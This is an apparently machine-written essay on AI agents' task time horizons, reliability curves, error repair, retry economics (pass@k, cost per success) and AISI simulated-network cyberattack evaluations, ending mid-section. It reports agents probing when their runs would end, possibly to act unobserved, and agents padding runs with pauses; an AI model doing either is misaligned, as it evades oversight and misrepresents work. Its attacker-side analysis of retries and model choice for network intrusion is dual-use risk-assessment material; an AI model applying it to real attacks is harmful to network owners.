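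The HAWK attack took at least 120 times as long as the ECDSA answer, but it was not necessarily 120 times as hard. No person had solved either problem, so there are no human times to compare. The ECDSA puzzle may have been quick for anyone who started with the right guess, because there are only about 63 million seconds in two years when the clock could have been read. The difference in running time also does not measure danger. The ECDSA answer made a hidden weakness less likely, while the HAWK attack damaged a candidate for a US standard, although nobody was using it yet.

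Both results still support the view that speed matters. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model weakened it in 60 hours. If a criminal had found a comparable flaw in a system already in use, the people defending that system would have had little warning.

### Long runs that add nothing

A long run is no better evidence of ability than a short one, because how long an agent keeps going depends partly on what people tell it. In the AES work, Claude ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find. After the researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, later runs continued for days.

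Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and added an instruction to work for a set time, from 75 seconds to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, with a different requested time on each run, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

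| Agent's model | Runs that ended on time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 62% |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest. Astra kept far closer to the requested time. It ran about twelve times as long on the longest requests but improved its score on only 23% of tasks. Extra time sometimes made a large difference. On one computer-use task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

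Some agents filled the requested time by pausing. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then issued a command to pause. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. When no duration was requested, the agents' median running times on the 222 tasks were only 6 to 13 minutes. *BIABench* also suggests that longer runs don't necessarily achieve more, since the average scores of the shortest and longest thirds of runs on each task differed by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

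An agent's control over timing might still matter for safety. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end. An agent that can keep time could in principle wait until nobody is watching. *AgentTime* notes that the pauses it reports are not evidence of this. The agents had a plain reason to wait, because they were instructed to work for a full period.

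### How long people leave agents alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

These times are shorter than the horizon of about five hours that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, but they measure elapsed time, while the horizon measures how long tasks take people. If agents were eight times as fast as people at programming, an agent could do six hours of human work in a 45-minute turn. More capable models may also finish the same work sooner, so turns could become shorter as agents improve.

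Other figures suggest that agents now do more between interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*.

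People may still be watching an agent when they approve fewer of its actions. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

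Stepping in works only if the person does it before the agent takes an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify about a million actions by agents of many kinds, and 0.8% of them, or one in 125, appeared irreversible. The agent in the simulated company acted every 13 or 14 seconds. At that pace 125 actions take about 28 minutes, so a person who checked every half hour would find an average of about one irreversible action since the last check. Many such actions are harmless, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

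## The view that high reliability is the limit

Irreversible actions can ruin an agent's own plans as well as harm other people. An intruder who sets off an alarm cannot take it back, and money sent to the wrong account may be gone for good. People who see reliability as the limit argue that a long harmful plan needs many steps to go right, and that an agent that fails half the time would almost certainly make a mistake that ends the plan.

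### How failures add up

Dividing a project into many short stages may get around a limit on task length, but an agent that often fails at those stages is still unlikely to complete the project. Suppose that a month of harmful work divides into twenty one-day stages, all of which must succeed, and that an agent has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing the plan is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. At 98% per stage the chance is 67%, and at 99% it is 82%.

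In a note for METR, Kwa set 98% reliability as the minimum for some ordinary work. A harmful plan can require equally high reliability when its errors are hard to spot, because an agent that cannot tell whether one stage worked may base the next on a mistake.

An early error can also spread through both the text an agent works from and the environment it is changing, and later actions may not reverse it (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, *AgentRewind*, 2026). Their software saves matching copies of both, so that the agent can go back and try again with what it has learned. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments, but it depends on controlling the environment, and an intruder cannot return a victim's network to the state it was in before the alarm was raised.

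Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause new damage. Wang and colleagues warn that the agent may repeat an action that has already gone through, such as a payment. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. An agent writes a new request each time, so the second may not match the first.

### Ord's half-life

The result of the twenty-stage calculation depends on how many stages someone divides the plan into. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a model that avoids this problem. Ord borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The model is based on the hazard rate, which here means the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far.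 Ord suggested that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate for each minute the task would take a human.

Let h be the agent's 50% horizon. The agent gets through the first h hours of human work with probability one half. If the hazard rate is constant, it has the same chance of getting through the next h hours, so it completes a task of length 2h a quarter of the time and one of length 3h an eighth of the time. In general, its chance of completing a task of length t is

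S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, which is why Ord calls h a half-life, although he counts human time instead of clock time. To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and take logarithms:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.8 this gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 0.99 it gives 0.0145h, about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

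The model explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day cannot simply do a day's work twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The chance of success depends only on the total length of the work, so it is the same for one hour-long task as for six ten-minute tasks in a row.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, whereas the model predicts a third. Human success fell more slowly than the model predicts, from about half of the tasks at an hour and a half to more than 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give less than 1%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes,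 but noted that mixing stronger and weaker people in one curve could produce the same pattern.

Under the model, if horizons keep doubling, agents will reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length 6.1 doublings after they reach 50%. Ord put the delay at about four years, using a doubling time of seven months. At the more recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would be a little over two years. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, so someone who accepts that a plan needs 99% reliability could still expect agents to reach that level fairly soon.

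### Different curves through the same point

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard falls over the course of the task when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. On his reading, a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an AI agent's failure rate falls less from its early level. Stronger models had lower hazard rates throughout, but their k was no closer to the human value.

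Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a curve with a second adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

METR's own curve gives different high-reliability horizons again. Rearranging the formula p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b) gives

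t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The table applies all three curves to an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The slope b of 0.86 is about the value Zhao (2026) fitted to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 12.9 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve, b = 0.86 | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 23% |
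| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |

The same headline number can go with 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 17. The two curves that give lower success rates on short tasks also give higher ones on very long tasks, so an agent might be too unreliable for routine office work and still have a fair chance of completing a month-long project.

METR's data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Hamilton compared METR's curve with the Weibull on 14 AI models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. The two nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information lies. Ord reports that, in Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible apart from the data, but calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

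### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks than METR has. Kwa estimates about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, while METR's whole set in early 2026 had 228. Even if an agent succeeded on all 300, the result would only just rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Without enough variety, the set might also lack the kind of task that the agent would fail in real use.

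The scoring would have to be almost perfect too. Kwa says that far fewer than 1% of tasks can have errors in the task or its label. If 2% of tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would put every agent's 99% horizon at zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

Extending the existing curve is a poor substitute, because a single slope determines both ends. In his research note for METR, Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve. With the slope of about 0.61 that Zhao fitted to this model, an agent with a 50% horizon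 of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, a figure that reflects the shape of the curve more than the agent's ability.

People disagree even about the 80% horizon. Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's figures for it are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. But a tenfold error is hard to reconcile with Barry's alternatives for Claude Opus 4.6, which differed by only about a factor of two and included curves that follow the observed success rates without a fixed formula.

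### What a success curve cannot show

Ord's reversal rests on a curve that averages over many tasks, and averaging can make the hazard rate seem to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose that an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with a constant hazard rate for each kind. Its half-life is one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks, 25.0% of ten-hour tasks and 23.4% of eleven-hour tasks. The first hour therefore removes 28% of its successes, while the eleventh removes only 7% of those that remain. This is because almost all the successes remaining at ten hours are on easy tasks, which have the lower hazard rate.

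Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao proves it in general. If METR's curve has a slope b, the hazard within each task could follow a Weibull curve with any k of b or more, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. A slope of 0.86 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply. Likewise, in Hamilton's fits, a k of 0.6 for the average curve means only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all produce exactly the same curve.

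Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task, because every hour is equally dangerous. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour of the long task is safer than a fresh first hour, so the two short runs are riskier. If the hazard rises, the two short runs are safer. This reasoning applies to both easy and hard tasks, so mixing them does not bias the comparison. Zhao therefore measured how often two runs both succeeded, and looked for the longer task length at which a single run succeeded equally often. If the hazard were constant, that length would be exactly twice the original.

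For five frontier models in METR's first data release (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), it was only about 1.2 to 1.35 times as long, and the 95% ranges all stayed below double. This result comes from runs agreeing with each other more than they would if they were independent, which also bears on whether a second attempt is independent of the first. It corresponds to a k of between 2.3 and 4.1 within tasks, which means the hazard rises as the task goes on. That counts against both Ord's constant hazard and the falling hazard that replaced it.

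This conclusion depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. A server fault that spoils several runs at once would make their outcomes more alike than the task's difficulty explains, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao guarded against this by using pairs of runs from batches that started at different times, but a fault that lasted across batches would still distort the result. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR's curve must have the right shape.

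The most doubtful assumption is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, the result might mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. The result is also weaker in METR's later release, where Zhao could compare batches for only five frontier models and it held for three. When he kept only tasks with measured human times and used all pairs of runs, none of ten frontier models showed a clear rise in hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore fragile, but these doubts do not affect the proof that the success curve cannot reveal a falling hazard.

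If Zhao's result holds, the very short 99% horizons in the table would come from averaging projects that suit the agent with projects that do not. Suppose that, within a particular kind of project, k is 2.5 and the agent's 50% point is 40 hours. The agent would then complete a seven-hour version 99% of the time and an 80-hour version only 2% of the time. An attacker who knew which projects suited the agent could get dependable work from it, up to a fairly sharp limit on length, even if its average reliability were poor.

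### The same task at different lengths

Researchers can study the hazard within a task directly by making the same task longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

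Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even if its total was already wrong, so the fall was not just old errors carrying forward. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text causes some of the decline. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did. Language models learn to continue text in the way it has begun, and a history full of errors seems to make further errors more likely.

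Larger models still showed this effect, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not. Thinking also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Zhao's five models include thinking models such as o3 and GPT-5, so this effect is unlikely to explain why their hazard appears to rise. That makes the other explanation, that difficulty grows faster than human time, more plausible.

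In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on four kinds of task at up to five lengths. In one kind, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but only 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the hazard were constant, meaning the chance of failure was the same at each link, the result for eight links would imply about 76% success with sixteen. Across all the tasks, though, a constant hazard per step fitted the results better than the alternatives for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

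Accuracy per step in Mittal's longer runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered once they had gone wrong, so early errors may have caused some of the later ones. Shortening the agents' history made success fall faster as tasks grew, which suggests that the number of dependent steps reduced success more than the length of the text did.

Compounding can also work in an agent's favour. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can go 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. At 99.9%, it can go 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that gains that look tiny on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Their formula, like the argument that high reliability is the limit, assumes that one uncorrected error ruins the task.

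### Whether agents repair their errors

An agent that notices a mistake may be able to correct it and carry on. If it makes errors at a constant rate and repairs a share r of them, only the remaining 1 − r are fatal, so its half-life becomes 1/(1 − r) times as long. Repairing half its errors doubles the half-life, and repairing nine in ten makes it ten times as long.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made on desktop and web tasks. The agents repaired 725 (52%) without help, typically within two or three steps. One agent looking up a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognised the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. If the two made errors equally often,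 that difference alone would make the newer model's half-life about 1.6 times as long.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Easier tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely, so repairs may not explain the whole gap. The 21% still counts against the view that every step must succeed, because these agents reached their goal without repairing any of their errors.

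Other evidence is less favourable to agents. *ReflectPO (2026)*, which trains models on examples of recovery, reports that the small model Qwen3-8B initially recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, information available to the agents contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These runs show that having evidence of an error is often not enough for agents to correct it, but the sample excludes every run that an agent rescued, so it cannot show how often repair works.

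Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of these runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Reminders may help with simpler errors. In a long but easy task in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a wrong count persisted once it was in the model's history. When the experimenter stated the correct count before every message, no counting errors appeared, but stating it once did not reliably work. An agent working alone would have to keep the correct record itself.

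METR scores only the final result, so its horizons already include the benefit of errors that agents repair during a task. Raising a measured success rate of 50% to allow for those repairs would count them twice. The measured rate doesn't include repairs made between stages of a longer plan. In the twenty-stage plan, an agent that fails half of its stages might notice a failure and fix it before going on. If it repaired 52% of its failed stages, it would get through each stage 76% of the time and complete the plan about once in 240 attempts, compared with once in a million without repairs. If it repaired 90%, it would complete the plan 36% of the time. However, a failed day of work is probably harder to repair than a misplaced click, and repairs don't help after a mistake has set off the alarm.

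## The view that one success in many attempts is enough

Some harmful projects can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. For example, someone can search for a flaw in a widely used program on their own computer. People who hold this view argue that a success rate of 50%, or far lower, is enough in such cases, because the attacker needs only one success.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not help to predict the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

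pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a study of the software around AI agents, credits pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to work by Chen and colleagues in 2021. The chance that all k attempts succeed, pass^k, is p^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 50% and the agent makes five attempts, pass@k is 97% and pass^k is 3%. An attacker who needs one success could therefore almost count on an agent that would nearly always fail an employer who needs all five.

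The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is log(0.05)/log(1 − p), rounded up.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts until the first success | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

When p is small, the last column is about 3/p. Retries can therefore let an agent complete tasks well beyond its 50% horizon. The agent with a 12-hour horizon and a 7% chance of completing a month-long task would need 42 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success, or about 600 if the slope of its success curve were 2 instead of 1. Copies of the agent could make these attempts at the same time.

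Retries help far more if the agent can repeat only the stage that failed. In the twenty-stage plan with a 50% chance of success at each stage, an agent that had to start again after every failure would attempt, on average, about two million stages before it finished. If it could see that a stage had failed and repeat only that one, it would need an average of 40.

The formula applies to one task, so using a benchmark's average success rate as p can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which studies how training affects repeated attempts, calculates pass@k for each problem before taking the average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts overall. If it has a 10% chance on every task, 29 attempts at each task will solve about 95% of them. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, 29 attempts at each will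 still solve only 10%. Whenever the agent's chance of success varies between tasks, repeated attempts will solve a smaller share of them than the formula predicts from the average.

Researchers estimate pass@k for a task from n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, by asking how many of the possible sets of k attempts contain no success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of eight attempts succeeded, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in four attempts is 79%. Wang and colleagues point out that this estimate is valid only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones, as an attack that somebody notices would.

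### What a success costs

If an attempt costs C dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is C/p. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs agents against simulated company networks. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a success costs on average $170 if p is 50%, $850 if p is 10% and $8,500 if p is 1%. Someone who wanted a 95% chance of success at p = 1% would need about $25,400 for 299 attempts, but could stop at the first success.

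A weak model can cost less per success than a stronger one. A run of the same size cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. If such a model succeeded once in 200 attempts, a success would cost $238, compared with $283 for a model that cost $85 a run and succeeded three times in ten. The comparison is hypothetical, because the cheap model might never succeed.

An attacker must also decide how long to let each attempt run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes cost per success, a measure proposed by the security company Irregular, as a guide to this choice. When the token budget per attempt is very small, the cost per success is high because hardly any attempts succeed. A larger budget lowers it until the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already made a fatal error or reached a dead end, and then it rises again. Cost per success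 followed this pattern on the hard tasks that AISI and Irregular tried.

Many short attempts cannot always replace a long one. To show how much budgets can matter, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the model had a 5% chance on each task, 25 short attempts would use as many tokens as the long one and succeed at least once 72% of the time. But if most of the tasks need more than 2 million tokens, every short attempt at those tasks would fail. For example, one of AISI's simulated networks takes a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

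### Telling success from failure

An attacker who has made a hundred attempts still has to find the one that worked. This is easy for a stolen password or a mathematical proof that a computer program can check, but harder for a scientific design that takes months to test. Wang and colleagues say that cost per success must include review, failed attempts and recovery. If each attempt costs $85 and has a 10% chance of success, and an expert charges $150 to check it, a success costs $2,350 on average, compared with $850 without the expert's review.

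Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter more as successes get rarer. Suppose p is 1% and a checker accepts every real success but also 5% of the failures. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 would succeed, and the checker would accept all of them and 495 failures. About five out of six accepted results would be failures, and the attacker would not know which.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, on a hard set of geometry problems, doubling the number of answers per problem from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. A trained method chose the final answer from these candidates, and its accuracy barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%.

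*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model benefits from knowing whether it has succeeded. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on five benchmarks and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the models were told after each submission whether it was correct, or were given a partial score. In the other half, they were told only that their answer had been saved.

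On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. One of these was TerminalBench, where an agent works at a command line and can often test its own work, so it may need outside feedback less.

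Even the gains without feedback are higher than an attacker would get by using only the last answer, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### AISI's simulated networks

In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported results from AISI's hardest test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find. Each model worked without human help.

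| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row do not prove near-perfect reliability, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that about one time in twenty. But at 78% or more, two attempts would give at least a 95% chance of success, so further retries would add little.

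The conditions were easier than a real attacker would face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. If that access removed the hardest step, it did so in every run, and could have turned an occasional success into a regular one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. If the model has no chance of breaching those targets, more attempts would not help.

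AISI's tests from earlier in 2026 fit the argument about retries better, because models succeeded in only some of the runs. The Last Ones, the 20-hour network mentioned above, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Across all ten attempts it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

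A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The original version had never completed it.

If the true success rate is 30%, nine independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so a 95% chance could take anywhere from 3 to 44 attempts. Failed attempts also had few consequences by design, because these networks had no active defenders and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alert.

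The blogger Bowley objects, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, that even cheap failures can add up to a significant cost. Bowley roughly estimates that the April result cost $2,900 to $3,500 per success on The Last Ones. A human expert would need 14 hours and charge $1,750 to $2,625, so the person would be cheaper as well as more reliable. But if the expert needed 20 hours, as AISI estimates, the same hourly rates would give $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the AI. Bowley's figures also imply around $1,000 per attempt, more than ten times the $85 given for the Opus models. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a harder network for a median of $168. An attacker who cannot find or trust a human expert might also be willing to pay more for the AI.

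### How much retries add on other tests

On sets of varied tasks, retries usually add much less than the formula would predict from the average success rate. *CWE-bench* (2026) asked agents to repair security flaws and gave them four attempts at each of 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks, sometimes on 44 and never on the other 68, so its average success rate was at least about 60%. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, GPT-6 Astra would have solved about 97% of the tasks within four attempts, but it solved 72.8%.

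Claude Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer tasks every time, 132, but it solved another 66 at least once in four attempts, bringing its total to 79.2%. Retries help most with tasks that a model solves only sometimes, while changing the model can help with tasks it never solves. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did, so together they solved 86%. An attacker who can afford eight attempts might do better to divide them between two models than to use only one.

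Other results show the same flattening. On 29 game-programming tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. The second attempt added about as many tasks as it would if attempts were independent, but the third added only one, while the formula predicts about four. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of a large set of command-line tasks on the first attempt and 27.9% within three. After three attempts, it had solved nothing in 20 of the 46 task families.

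The best agent for an attacker may not be the best for an employer. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while Opus completed 17 at least once and six every time. A bank would prefer Opus, but Gemini would suit someone who needed a single success on as many tasks as possible. The difference between 19 and 17 tasks could easily be chance, however.

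McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the two software tests and on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 3 to 6 percentage points. The large gains came on questions whose answers are hard to check without an answer key, where an attacker would have the most trouble identifying the correct answer.

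Newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though this was on only 12 problems. These models seem to benefit more from continuing a long run, where they can learn from a failed approach, than from starting again.

### How long an agent succeeds only sometimes

Retries matter most when an agent succeeds at a task only occasionally, and the Zero Energy results suggest that this stage can be short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra, from the same company, succeeded in every run it completed. AISI's chief executive, whom Constantin quotes, had expected the test to last much longer. If there was an intermediate stage, it fell between the two releases and nobody measured it.

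The success curves give a rough idea of how long the stage could last, if it is defined as the period in which the success rate on a task rises from 10% to 90% and horizons double every 131 days. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, the horizon would have to grow about 166-fold, which would take more than two and a half years. But that curve averages over tasks that suit an agent and tasks that do not. If the hazard within a particular kind of project rises with a k of 2.5, as in the example based on Zhao's work, the horizon only has to grow 3.4-fold, and the stage lasts less than eight months. Zhao's evidence for such values is fragile, but they would imply a sharp change on a single task.

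The stage does exist for some tasks, since two models and two versions of one of them completed The Last Ones only some of the time. Zero Energy is also a single network, on which AISI has reported results for three models from one company. The extra starting access may have made the change look sharper.

Defenders would have little warning if the stage in which models succeed only occasionally were short. An evaluator who sees ten failures in ten attempts cannot rule out a true success rate of 26%, and ruling out 1% takes 299 failures in a row. An attacker who paid for 299 attempts could therefore succeed with a model that had failed every run of an ordinary test, and the next model might succeed on the first attempt.

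## Whether a failed attempt is cheap and the next one a fresh chance

Paying for 299 attempts makes sense only if each one is a new chance of success and the failures don't get the attacker caught. The view that one success is enough depends on both conditions. The view that the need for high reliability limits the harm an agent could do is strongest where a single failure ends the plan.

### How often repeated runs agree

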